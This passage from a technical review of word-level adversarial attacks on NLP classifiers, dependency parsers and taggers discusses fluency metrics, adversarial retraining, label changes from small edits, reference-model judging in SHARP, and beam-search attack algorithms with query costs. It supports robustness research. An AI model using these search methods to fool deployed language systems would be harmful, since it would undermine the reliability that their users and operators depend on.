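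A search for adversarial examples falls somewhere between these cases. At each step it compares sentences that differ by a word or so, which suits perplexity. But the words usually differ in meaning, so a candidate can score better just by making the sentence more commonplace. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A fluency term would rank the sentence with the opposite meaning far above the one with a harmless typo.

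Perplexity is an even worse measure of fluency across different kinds of text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, studied text from language models pushed towards a topic such as carrots. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. A large language model rated the fluency, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's on about 1,200 samples. Some of the worst text repeated one phrase over and over, which is easy to predict, while some of the most fluent was ornate and hard to predict. The finding applies only partly to word-level attacks, which change some of the words in a human sentence and so should rarely produce endless repetition.

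Very low perplexity can be a warning sign. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.7 for human reference text and 9.0 for text from a Mistral model, which it describes as too smooth to pass as human. A score that divides by perplexity keeps rising as perplexity falls, however predictable the sentence already is. The 67 in SHARP's results without r is probably an example of this.

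A language model's internal activations may provide a better measure of grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on these activations to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe generally beat average log-probability on tests of grammar. On Swedish sentences, a probe trained only on English scored 0.83 on the measure that Hu and colleagues used, against 0.66 for log-probability from the same model. The probe was worse than log-probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as expected of a measure of grammar alone.

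An attacker could use such a probe even in a black-box attack, since the language model that judges fluency belongs to the attacker. But a search that tries to raise the probe's output might find sentences that fool the probe as well as the victim model.

### The argument that fluent examples are better training data

Fluency has a cost in success rate, so an attacker who only wants to show that a model can fail might reasonably do without it. The case for paying the cost rests mostly on retraining. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues make the argument with a drawing of a classifier's decision boundary, the line that separates inputs it labels one way from inputs it labels another. It has four premises:

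1. Real sentences occupy a small region among all possible strings of words. Fluent adversarial examples lie inside it and garbled ones lie outside.
2. Retraining moves the boundary until the model labels the added examples correctly.
3. For garbled examples, the model can do this by moving the boundary only outside the region of real sentences.
4. Accuracy on real sentences, and resistance to fluent attacks, depend only on where the boundary runs inside the region.

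If all four hold, garbled examples teach the model little that is useful, and fluent ones improve it where it counts.

Training on garbled examples isn't reliably harmless, because a network doesn't necessarily fit them in the way that least affects its handling of real sentences. When Morris and colleagues retrained a classifier on TextFooler's output, which often contained grammatical errors, it became much less accurate on unedited reviews. Some of the examples may have had wrong labels because the edits had changed their meaning, which would do damage even if the text were fluent.

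Fluent examples lie among real sentences almost by definition, but only if "fluent" means acceptable to a person. An example with low perplexity may not be fluent in this sense.

### What retraining achieved

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues retrained their film-review classifier from scratch, adding examples from one attack at a time, and then attacked each new model with all three attacks. These are the success rates:

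| Examples added in training | Genetic attack | Black-box MHA | White-box MHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Genetic attack | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Black-box MHA | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| White-box MHA | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

MHA still fooled classifiers retrained on its examples between 95.7% and 100% of the time, so the retraining barely worked as a defence. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues stress that MHA's examples reduced the genetic attack's success by more than the genetic attack's own examples did. The gap is at most 1.4 points, which is 14 reviews if they again attacked 1,000, and could easily be chance. Better evidence for their view is that the genetic attack's examples gave no protection against MHA, while black-box MHA's examples reduced black-box MHA's own success by three points. In the table, a model that takes far more queries to defeat looks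 no stronger if it still falls within the limit.

Accuracy on unedited sentences improved a little. For entailment, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added 250 adversarial examples to training sets of different sizes. With 10,000 training sentences, accuracy was 58.9% without added examples, 60.0% with examples from white-box MHA and 58.8% with examples from the genetic attack. With 30,000, the corresponding figures were 65.8%, 66.9% and 66.1%. With 100,000, they were 73.0%, 73.5% and 73.6%, so MHA no longer had an advantage.

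White-box MHA had the lowest perplexity, so these gains fit the argument if perplexity is the right measure of fluency. But the volunteers ranked white-box MHA as the least fluent of the three, and if they are right, something else about the examples may explain the gains, such as their closeness to the points where the model goes wrong.

SHARP's retraining results are also small but more consistent. For the tagger, Zhang, Jia and colleagues added 1,000 examples to the training set, and accuracy rose from 97.55% to 97.76%. An earlier attack, which trains a separate model to write adversarial sentences, had gained 0.13 points in the same setting. For the parser, they added about 8,000 examples, and the unlabeled attachment score rose from 95.37 to 95.53, which removes about one error in 29. A significance test gave a p-value of 0.000016, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to the choice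 of test sentences. The test only resamples those sentences, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary if they trained the parser again.

Resistance to attack improved more. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran SHARP against the retrained parser, it got 28.0% of words wrong, down from 32.8% before retraining.

They then repeated the parser's retraining with examples that the search had found without the meaning factor, and the attachment score dropped to 94.57. That is 0.8 points below the parser with no adversarial training, or about 17% more errors. These examples were almost the same as the ones that helped on every measure in the earlier table, with a BERTScore of 0.91 instead of 0.92 and a perplexity of 220 instead of 188. Zhang, Jia and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples matters for retraining. One possible reason for the drop is that, without the meaning factor,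 many searches ended at similar sentences, and thousands of near-duplicates distorted the training set. The averages in the table wouldn't reveal this, because each sentence is scored separately. Chance variation between training runs could also explain part of the drop.

None of this directly tests the argument for fluency. A direct test would require retraining a parser on the examples found without the fluency factor (perplexity 673), and Zhang, Jia and colleagues don't report doing that.

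## When a small edit changes the correct answer

Researchers need the correct answer to the edited sentence to count an attack as a success or to retrain a model on the attack's output. Most attacks rely on the assumption that the edit doesn't change the correct answer, but it often does.

Researchers call a model sensitive if a small edit changes its answer but not the correct answer, and they call a task sensitive if a small edit changes the correct answer. An edit produces an adversarial example only if it causes the model to make a mistake, so changing the correct answer is not enough.

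Let y be the correct answer to the original sentence x, y′ the correct answer to the edited sentence x′, and F the victim model. The edited sentence is a real adversarial example if F(x′) ≠ y′. An attack that assumes the answer hasn't changed checks whether F(x′) ≠ y instead. The two tests agree when y′ = y. When y′ ≠ y, the attack counts a model as fooled if it correctly changes its answer and as robust if it wrongly keeps the old one.

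*Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with "I am a writer", which an attack might turn into "I fire a writer". In the usual scheme for English, "writer" is the main word of the original and the other three words depend on it. In the new sentence, "fire" is the main word, and "I" and "writer" depend on it. Only "a" still depends on the same word, so a perfect parse of the new sentence would get one word out of four right if graded against the old tree.

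### How often the answer changes

Zhang, Jia and colleagues measured how often SHARP's edits change the correct answer. They attacked a sentiment classifier and a dependency parser, replaced the same proportion of words for each, and asked annotators to label the edited sentences. The correct answer had changed in about 20% of the sentiment examples and about 80% of the parsing examples. The two sets scored similarly on automatic measures. Perplexity was 142 for parsing and 144 for sentiment, and BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was 0.94 for parsing and 0.92 for sentiment.

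The comparison used a different attack for each task, which weakens it. The sentiment examples were edited with PWWS, which replaces words with listed synonyms, and the parsing examples with the fast gradient sign method. The text version of that method that Han and colleagues describe does nothing to preserve grammar. Some of the gap between 20% and 80% probably comes from the attacks rather than the tasks.

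A review also has only one sentiment label, whereas a dependency tree assigns a head to every word, and changing any head changes the tree. If each word in a 22-word sentence independently had a 7% chance of getting a new head, the whole tree would stay the same only about 20% of the time (0.93^22). So a sentence's tree can change even when most of its words keep their heads.

### Classification isn't safe either

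MHA's entailment examples show the same problem in a classification task. In the pair about the man with a microphone, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that the black-box version changed "near his mouth" to "near his car", and the white-box version changed it to "near his home". The premise mentions neither a car nor a home, so the model was right to change its answer to neutral both times, but the attack counted both as successes.

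The other example is also doubtful. The premise describes three men sitting on a beach with refuse carts in front of them, and the original hypothesis, "empty trash cans are sitting on a beach", was labelled a contradiction. White-box MHA replaced "empty" with "the", and the model's answer became entailment, which is defensible because a refuse cart is close to a trash can. MHA's success rates on entailment, 86.6% for the black-box version and 88.6% for the white-box one, therefore include an unknown number of cases where the model's answer was correct.

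Several teams have asked people whether edited texts keep their original label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, compared human labels for the original and edited versions of 100 film reviews and 100 entailment pairs. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) had 378 people judge the sentiment of texts from nine attacks. *TCAB* (2022) collected five judgements on each of 5,581 attacked texts from sentiment analysis and abuse detection. In one text, the attack had changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people write the edits, which fooled the classifier about half the time. Other people then judged the successful edits.

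| Study | Edited texts | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | TextFooler on film reviews | 92% |
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | TextFooler on entailment | 85% |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Nine attacks on sentiment | 71.9% |
| *TCAB* | Attacks on sentiment and abuse detection | 67.6% |
| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples* | People's own edits on sentiment | 58% |

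The highest label-preservation figures for TextFooler come from the paper that introduced it, but the studies are hard to compare. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that there is no standard way to measure whether an edit preserves the label, and that the result depends on the instructions, the dataset and how strict the judges are.

The 378 participants also made mistakes on unedited texts, giving the expected label to only 88.78% of them. If they misread edited texts equally often, the share p that kept its sentiment satisfies 0.8878p + 0.1122(1 − p) = 0.7186, so p is about 0.78. Under that assumption, the correct answer changed for about 22% of the examples, close to the 20% that SHARP's annotators found with a single attack. Results varied widely between attacks. For four of the nine, people gave the expected label to more than 80%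 of texts, and for two they did little better than chance.

The 58% for people's own edits suggests that the problem lies partly in the task. The writers understood the texts, yet about two in five of their successful edits changed the sentiment. A word that strongly affects a sentiment classifier is often one that expresses the text's sentiment.

An attack that looks for changed answers also can't find the opposite failure, where the correct answer changes and the model's doesn't. Contrast sets can reveal this failure. To make one, an expert makes small edits to an example that often change the correct answer, and writes down the new one. The model passes only if it gets every version right. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found that the language model Flan-T5-11B did much better on the original items than on whole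 sets. An expert can write about 1,000 examples in a week, which is much slower than an automatic search, but the expert labels each example instead of assuming its answer.

### Editing without changing the tree

For parsing, one remedy is to restrict the edits so that the original tree remains correct. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) takes candidate replacements from BERT and keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word. It doesn't replace pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numerals or punctuation. Edits are allowed to change the meaning, because a parser should analyse "black" and "white" in the same way. Replacing "stock" with "exchange" in "the futures and stock markets ripped apart" made the parser assign four wrong heads.

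Three postgraduates with experience in parsing then compared 100 original sentences with their black-box edits and judged that 25% of the edits had changed the syntax. The figure for white-box edits was 20%.

Replacing a word with another of the same part of speech can change the correct parse tree. In "He ate the pasta with a fork", "with" depends on "ate". Replacing "fork" with "sauce", also a singular noun, makes it depend on "pasta". Replacing prepositions is riskier still, and Zheng and colleagues don't do it in their main attack. In a separate test, they replaced words of one class at a time. The attack succeeded on 67% of sentences when they edited only prepositions, compared with 48% for verbs and 24% for nouns. They attribute this to structures that are hard to attach. Another likely reason is that a new preposition often has a different correct head, so some of the parses counted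 as errors were correct.

Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, filtered more strictly, also requiring similar word vectors, a pass from a grammar checker and at most a small rise in perplexity. Their annotators found altered syntax in 15 of 100 edits. The judges and sentences also differed, so the drop from 25% to 15% only suggests that stricter filtering helps.

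The extra filters lowered the success rate. The attack fooled the parser on 44% of sentences, compared with 51% for the attack of Zheng and colleagues. If the sentences whose correct answer changed were spread evenly between successes and failures, 25% of the older attack's successes would be invalid, compared with 15% for the stricter attack. If they were all among the successes, the invalid shares would be nearly half (25 out of 51) for the older attack and 34% for the stricter one.

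Each filter lowered the success rate. With only the part-of-speech check, the attack succeeded on 89% of sentences. Adding the check on word vectors lowered this to 75%, the grammar checker to 71% and the limit on perplexity to 44%. BERT's suggestions passed the filters least often, at 1.9%, compared with 10% for those from word vectors. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about attacks against classifiers. It found that taking the top 48 or 50 suggestions of a masked language model doesn't work without a further check on word similarity. SHARP also relies on a masked model and has no such check on individual words.

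These results also help interpret the 80% from SHARP's sensitivity test. Parse trees change in most edited sentences when the edits aren't restricted to protect them, and in perhaps a fifth when they are.

### Letting two other models decide

SHARP inserts and deletes words, so it can't keep the original parse tree. An inserted word, for example, needs a head. SHARP uses a method from Han and colleagues, which estimates the new correct parse with two reference models trained for the same task as the victim model. If both models give the same parse, the method treats it as correct.

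Let V(x) be the victim model's answer to a sentence x, and let A(x) and B(x) be the answers of the reference models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues define

r(x) = sim(A(x), B(x)) + [1 − sim(V(x), A(x))] + [1 − sim(V(x), B(x))]

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. For parsing, it is the share of words to which two parsers give the same head. Han and colleagues use the same sum without the constant 2. SHARP multiplies r by its other factors, and adding 2 keeps r positive.

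Since each term is an average over words, r is too, and each word contributes one of three values:

| Answers for a word | Contribution to r |
|---|---|
| All three models agree | 1 |
| The victim model agrees with only one reference model | 1 |
| All three models differ | 2 |
| The reference models agree and the victim model differs | 3 |

For example, in a ten-word sentence, all three parsers might agree on six words, the victim alone might differ on three, and the victim might agree with B but not A on one. The sum would then be 6 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 16, so r would be 1.6.

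A word on which all three models differ contributes 2, twice as much as one on which they agree, even though the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. This gives some credit to sentences that are hard for every parser, including those that are hard because they are bad English. The fluency factor in the full score works against this.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues calculate their reported success rates using only words on which the two reference models, A and B, agree. Han and colleagues had counted every word on which the three models didn't all agree, so a disagreement between A and B counted as a success for the attack. Recalculating lowered the older attack's token-level success rate from 24.1% to 5.6%.

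### Choosing the reference models

Reference models are useful only if they rarely make the same mistake. Han and colleagues treat the models' consensus as correct whether it is right or wrong, so they want accurate models with different designs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues measure the difference between two models by dividing the number of errors they share by the number of errors that either makes, then subtracting the result from one.

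Their chosen pair, parsers A and B, made 83 errors in common. A made another 26 alone and B another 116, for a total of 225, so the diversity is 1 − 83/225 = 0.631. For comparison, they paired A with a parser of the same design, trained from a different random starting point. These two shared 103 errors, and one made 16 alone and the other 25, so the diversity is 1 − 103/144 = 0.285. The attack's token-level success rate was 12.9% with the more diverse pair and 5.2% with the similar pair.

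The measure has a flaw, since it can rise when a reference model becomes less accurate. If B made 232 errors that A did not share, instead of 116, diversity would rise from 0.631 to 0.757. B already makes more errors than A, 199 against 109. Accuracy has to be a separate requirement, as it is for Han and colleagues.

The comparison of 12.9% with 5.2% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference models compute both rates. A higher rate might mean that the search found more real errors, or that the reference models were easier to mislead. Han and colleagues ran a better test, in which people counted the errors. They found that 18.3% of words were wrong with two reference parsers of different designs, 13.6% with two of the same design as each other, and 11.4% with two of the victim's own design. Each figure comes from a small sample, but the ordering supports using different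 designs.

### The judges also guide the search

The reference models' consensus determines which edits SHARP keeps and its measured success rate, so any mistake in that consensus affects both the search and the evaluation.

Even unedited sentences often count as successful attacks. With parser A as the reference, the victim made at least one "error" in 36.7% of the original test sentences. The figure was 59.3% with parser B and 21.0% where the two agreed. Hybrid search raised these figures to 98.7%, 98.8% and 100%. The share of words marked wrong is more informative. Where the reference parsers agreed, it rose from 1.7% before the attack to 32.4% after it.

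The reference parsers' consensus also misses more than half of the victim's real errors. The victim's attachment score is 95.37, so it gets about 4.6% of words wrong on this test set, and the consensus catches at most 1.7 points of that. It misses the rest because the reference parsers either disagree with each other or make the same mistake as the victim.

The partial reply to the circularity objection is a check by people. The three volunteers who rated fluency also marked the victim's errors in 50 sentences from each attack:

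| Attack | Words wrong | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 15.3% | 42% |
| Han and colleagues | 23.8% | 70% |
| SHARP with hybrid search | 38.4% | 93% |

The volunteers found a parser error rate of 38.4%, higher than the automatic count of 32.4%. If SHARP had mostly exploited mistakes by the reference parsers, the volunteers would have found far fewer errors than the automatic count. Their figure is also about eight times the parser's ordinary error rate of 4.6%, so the attack finds real errors. For the tagger, the volunteers marked 10.4% of words wrong, and the reference taggers marked 10.7%.

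Fifty sentences is a small sample, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues give no human count for unedited sentences, so the 93% has no baseline. The volunteers may also not have been fully independent. In the earlier study by Han and colleagues, annotators could see the reference parsers' answers while they worked. Zhang, Jia and colleagues say only that their volunteers marked errors in the same way as the automatic evaluation. The judges may have been wrong about the sentence on the futures market, where the tagger's reading seems better than the listed answer.

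Zhang, Jia and colleagues also swapped the models' roles, making the original victim a reference parser and attacking parser A instead. Where the new reference parsers agreed, parser A got 30.8% of words wrong, almost as many as the original victim. This supports their claim that the method generalises, but it also means that a parser they had trusted as a reference is about as easy to mislead as the original victim.

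### What a strong search does to weak judges

A word adds 3 to the score r whether the victim is wrong about it or the victim is right and both reference models make the same mistake. Random editing would rarely produce the second kind of word, but a search favours edits that raise r. Suppose one edited sentence in 200 contained a mistake shared by the reference models. A search that tried 10 sentences would have about a 5% chance of finding one, and a search that tried 500, roughly SHARP's budget with 5 candidates, would have a 92% chance.

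Better optimisation can therefore raise the measured success rate without finding more real errors. This could bias comparisons between search strategies, since the best optimiser has the most opportunity to exploit the reference models' mistakes. The volunteers rated only the output of hybrid search, so the evidence that it outperforms beam search and sampling comes entirely from the reference models.

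Attacks on classifiers give more direct evidence that strong optimisers exploit such gaps. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* trained a text generator to fool a classifier while keeping the real sentiment, but the generator tended to produce text of the opposite sentiment. To discourage it from changing the sentiment completely, the paper changed the training target for a negative review from 100% positive to 60% positive and 40% negative.

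*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* trained a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier of financial news. Before this training, its paraphrases kept the correct label in every case that people checked, but they rarely fooled the classifier. Afterwards they fooled it far more often but kept the label in only 59% of cases, even though the training reward was meant to enforce the constraints. The most successful rival attack kept the label in 50%.

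A simple safeguard for SHARP would be to grade the finished sentences with parsers that took no part in the search. Results from Wang, Che and colleagues suggest that this would catch many of the reference parsers' errors. When they tested edits made against one parser on a copy trained from a different random starting point, the success rate fell from 55.3% to 45.0% for one type of word vector and from 50.6% to 34.8% for another. It fell to between 25% and 30% when the second parser used a different type of word vector. Many errors are specific to one trained model rather than to its design. This is probably also true of the reference parsers' errors, so a new pair of parsers would share fewer of them.

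Retraining gives some indirect support for the consensus. When Han and colleagues added 2,000 adversarial sentences, labelled by their reference parsers, to the victim's training data, the victim's attachment score rose from 95.42 to 95.63. Adding 2,000 ordinary news sentences on which the reference parsers agreed with each other but not with the victim raised it only to 95.46. Mostly wrong labels would probably have lowered the score, so the consensus seems good enough to learn from, but these results don't show how many labels were wrong.

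### Language models as judges

Large language models can also serve as judges. They are cheap, and the search need not have used them. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether attacks on a BERT classifier succeeded only by altering the meaning. HQA-Attack, an earlier attack, scored 62% for keeping the meaning on one dataset and 93% on another, so a score from one dataset is a poor guide to scores on others.

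A judge of this kind needs to be checked against human judgement. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) made this check on news articles that a language model had rewritten in a different tone. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals and found that the facts were preserved in all the neutral versions and in 70% of the negative ones, where most failures came from altered quotations. The study then measured how well a language model agreed with the expert. This check matters because attacks can degrade the judge as well as the victim model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether language models can recognise harmful output and found that, under attack, their verdicts were on average only slightly better than chance and greatly overstated the attacks' success.

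## Beam search

Beam search explores a large space by following only a few promising candidates at a time. Programmers used it for speech recognition in the 1970s and later for machine translation (Zhao, Ge et al., 2021, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*). In those uses it usually builds a sentence from left to right, whereas in an attack it edits a complete sentence. The beam width, b, is the number of edited sentences that the search keeps after each step.

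### The algorithm

Yoo and colleagues give the algorithm for an attack that only replaces words, and replaces each word at most once:

1. Put the original sentence in the beam.
2. For each sentence in the beam, make every new sentence that the constraints allow by replacing one word that is still original.
3. Run the victim model on all the new sentences and compute their scores.
4. If the highest-scoring sentence fools the model, return it and stop.
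5. Otherwise, keep the b highest-scoring new sentences as the next beam and go back to step 2.
6. If step 2 produces no new sentences, the attack has failed.

Greedy search is the same algorithm with b = 1.

Every sentence in a round has the same number of edits, so the search reaches sentences with two replaced words only after the one-word edits have failed. This tends to keep the number of changed words low.

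In step 5, the search selects only from the new sentences, not from the old beam. If every available replacement lowers the score, the search takes those that lower it least and continues, so it doesn't stop at a local optimum. However, it can't undo an edit, so a bad early replacement stays in every sentence built from it.

### The cost

Suppose a sentence has W words with T substitutes each. The first round scores W × T sentences at any width, because the beam contains only the original. In the second round, up to b sentences each have W − 1 words left to replace, in the third W − 2, and so on. If the attack never succeeds, the total is

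W·T + b·T·W(W − 1)/2

For large W, this grows in proportion to b × W² × T, the rate that Yoo and colleagues give. A ten-word sentence with five substitutes per word takes at most 275 queries with greedy search and 1,850 with a beam of eight, compared with about 60 million for trying every combination. A twenty-word sentence takes at most 1,050 and 7,700, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of queries. The actual numbers are a little lower if the program stores earlier results, because two sentences in the beam can lead to the same new one.

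A variant of greedy search uses fewer queries by first ranking the words by importance, as TextFooler does. The ranking takes W queries, and trying the substitutes for each word in that order takes at most W·T more, for a total of at most 60 for the ten-word sentence and 120 for the twenty-word one. However, this variant fixes the order in which it considers words before it has tried any substitutes.

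Beam search needs many queries by the standards of recent tests. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares attacks on a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5 at budgets of 50 to 500 queries per text. The first round of beam search alone takes 100 queries for a twenty-word sentence with five substitutes per word. *PivotAttack* also considers attackers who see only the model's final label, not its probabilities. Beam search as Yoo and colleagues define it wouldn't work there, because all the sentences that fail to change the label would have the same score.

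### SHARP's cheaper step

SHARP has more possible edits because it also inserts and deletes words. In a 22-word sentence with five candidates per position, there are 110 replacements, 110 insertions and 22 deletions. A full step with a beam of two would score 484 sentences, and 50 such steps would score 24,200. Scoring each sentence requires running the victim model, two reference models, a fluency model and BERTScore.

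Zhang, Jia and colleagues avoid this by drawing one type of edit and one word at random at each step and trying only the candidates for that edit. A step therefore scores at most b times the size of the candidate set. With their settings, that limit is 10 sentences per step, which keeps the whole search within 500 sentences instead of 24,200.

The drawback of this saving is that the search no longer compares positions, so it can choose the best word for a random place when a much better edit was available elsewhere. Zhang, Jia and colleagues choose replacement half the time, and insertion and deletion a quarter of the time each. If the sentence stays at 22 words, any given word has about a 32% chance of never being chosen for replacement in 50 steps. Two runs on the same sentence can also give different results, whereas Yoo and colleagues' version always gives the same one.

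The published description doesn't specify whether unedited sentences compete with edited ones for places in the beam. The difference matters most for deletion, which produces only one new sentence from each sentence in the beam. If they didn't compete, the search would accept every deletion it drew, or about 12 in 50 steps. The examples in the paper are too close to their originals for that, so the program probably lets unedited sentences stay.

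Zhang, Jia and colleagues also tested beam widths of one to four while holding the amount of computation constant, so a wider beam kept more sentences but considered fewer candidate words per position. A width of two worked best. With computation fixed, the gain from keeping more sentences soon runs out.

### A worked example

The following constructed example shows how a narrow beam can fail. A sentence has two words that may change, and each has two substitutes. Each word is represented by a digit, with 0 for the original and 1 or 2 for its substitutes, so "10" is the sentence with substitute 1 in the first position and the original word in the second. The search may edit each position once, and a score of 0.5 or more means the model is fooled.

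| | Second word 0 | Second word 1 | Second word 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| First word 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| First word 2 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The only adversarial example is 22. Either of its two edits alone lowers the score, from 0.20 to 0.15 or 0.18, but together they raise it to 0.60.

Every search begins by scoring the four one-word edits, which are 10 (0.30), 01 (0.25), 02 (0.18) and 20 (0.15). What follows depends on the width:

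| Width | Sentences kept | Two-word edits scored | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11, 12 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 10, 01 | 11, 12, 21 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 10, 01, 02 | 11, 12, 21, 22 | 0.60 |

Beam search with width 1 or 2 ends at 11, a local optimum where changing either word lowers the score. Width 3 succeeds because it keeps 02, a sentence that scores worse than the original.

A beam of three scores all eight edited sentences, so here it is no better than exhaustive search. For a longer sentence, it would score only a small fraction of the possible edited sentences. A wider beam isn't certain to do better there, because descendants of the extra sentences it keeps can push the solution's ancestor out of a later beam.

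### Comparison with other algorithms

Because the search space affects success far more than the search algorithm does, Yoo and colleagues compared algorithms within one space at a time. The table gives their results for Yelp reviews, with BERT as the victim model and word vectors as the source of substitutes. Query counts are averages per successful attack. The last column covers only reviews that every algorithm attacked successfully.

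| Algorithm | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Words ranked by importance | 33.2% | 187 | 6.5% |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 3.3% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% |

Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of 60 edited texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round it randomly edits each text and mixes it with its own best version so far and with the best text in the population. It had the highest success rate in this comparison, but used almost four times as many queries as the widest beam. The genetic algorithm used nearly as many queries as the widest beam and did worse than greedy search.

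The extra queries produce few additional successful attacks. Of the 1,000 Yelp reviews that Yoo and colleagues attacked, greedy search fooled BERT on 395 and a beam of eight on 427. Multiplying these counts by the average number of queries per successful attack gives about 320,000 queries for greedy search and 2.4 million for the beam, or about 64,000 extra queries for each additional success. These totals exclude failed attacks.

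The algorithms' success rates differ less on short texts. On film reviews with the same source of substitutes, greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35 queries, a beam of eight on 21.8% with 175, and particle swarm also on 21.8% but with 2,413. On textual entailment, greedy search succeeded on 19.8% with 7 queries, the beam on 20.1% with 18, and particle swarm on 20.1% with 1,248. A wide beam adds few queries there, partly because many attacks end in the first round, which takes the same number of queries at any width.

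Across all the datasets, sources of substitutes and victim models that Yoo and colleagues tried, beam search with a width of eight had an average success rate 2.1 percentage points higher than greedy search. The largest gain was 6.4 points, from 59.4% to 65.8%, for film reviews with WordNet synonyms. Particle swarm beat beam search by another 1.2 points on average but used about six times as many queries, excluding one extreme case.

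Beam search changed the smallest share of words in nearly every comparison, though greedy search came close. In a 150-word review, beam search's 3.2% is about five words and particle swarm's 6.6% is about ten. Algorithms that changed fewer words mostly raised perplexity less. On the Yelp reviews, perplexity rose by 20% with a beam of eight, 22% with greedy search and 47% with particle swarm. An algorithm that ranks the words first has to change them in that order, even when changing a lower-ranked word would have been enough. Particle swarm combines whole texts, which can add unnecessary edits.

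The best search method also depends on the query limit. On Yelp and film reviews, word ranking succeeded most often at low query limits, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for anything longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

### What the small gain says about local optima

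Keeping eight sentences instead of one helps by only about two points, which suggests that greedy search seldom gets stuck in local optima. But a beam of eight may be too narrow to escape the same optima, in which case the comparison would not reveal them.

The particle swarm results give a lower bound on how often greedy and beam search miss adversarial examples. Particle swarm fooled BERT on 472 Yelp reviews and greedy search on 395, so greedy search missed an adversarial example on at least 77 reviews, or 16% of those on which particle swarm succeeded. The beam of eight missed at least 45. Missed examples are therefore fairly common on long texts, and a moderately wider beam recovers fewer than half of the ones we know about. On the 500 film reviews, greedy search missed at least six by the same calculation.

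Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacking models like BERT may be an approximately submodular problem. A score is submodular if an edit never raises it more after other edits than before them. If edits also never lower the score, a classical result in optimisation guarantees that greedy search achieves at least half of the best possible gain for a given number of edits, and in practice it often does much better. The score in the constructed example is not submodular, because putting substitute 2 in the first position lowers it by 0.05 in the original sentence but raises it by 0.42 once the second word has changed. The small gains in the benchmark suggest that such pairs of edits are unusual in sentiment classification, where the effects of several mildly negative words tend to add up.

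The difference between algorithms may also be hard to see on this benchmark. Under the strict threshold, many texts probably have no adversarial example, and without constraints greedy search already finds one for every film review. Berger and colleagues concluded that the tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box attacks. If so, the tasks are also poorly suited to measuring how common local optima are.

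Only an exhaustive search can show for certain what a faster search has missed. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) makes this comparison for a different problem, in which a system infers a program from a few input-output examples and an attacker corrupts some of the outputs. On the tasks that needed two corruptions, greedy search failed and exhaustive search succeeded. Beam search with a width of 32 matched exhaustive search throughout. Greedy search failed because of a plateau, where the first corruption had no apparent effect until the second was added. The researchers designed these small tasks to need a certain number of corruptions, so the result shows that greedy search can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

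Plateaus, where edits leave the fooling term of the score unchanged, may matter more for parsing and tagging than for sentiment classification. A classifier's probability usually changes a little with every edit, so the search can use it to compare edits. The fooling term in SHARP's score depends on which heads or tags the models choose, so it stays the same until an edit changes at least one choice. Fluency and similarity still vary on a plateau, but they don't show which edits bring the parser closer to a mistake. Tests on classifiers may therefore understate how often beam search gets stuck in structured prediction.

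### Early choices and how to repair them

Many versions of beam search save queries by handling one word at a time. They rank the words by importance, try all the substitutes for the top word, keep the best b sentences, and then do the same for the next word. This removes the W² term from the number of queries, but it makes the early choices matter more, because every later sentence is built on the ones kept for the first word. The plain version also cannot skip a word, so it has to change a word even when every substitute makes the model more confident of the right answer.

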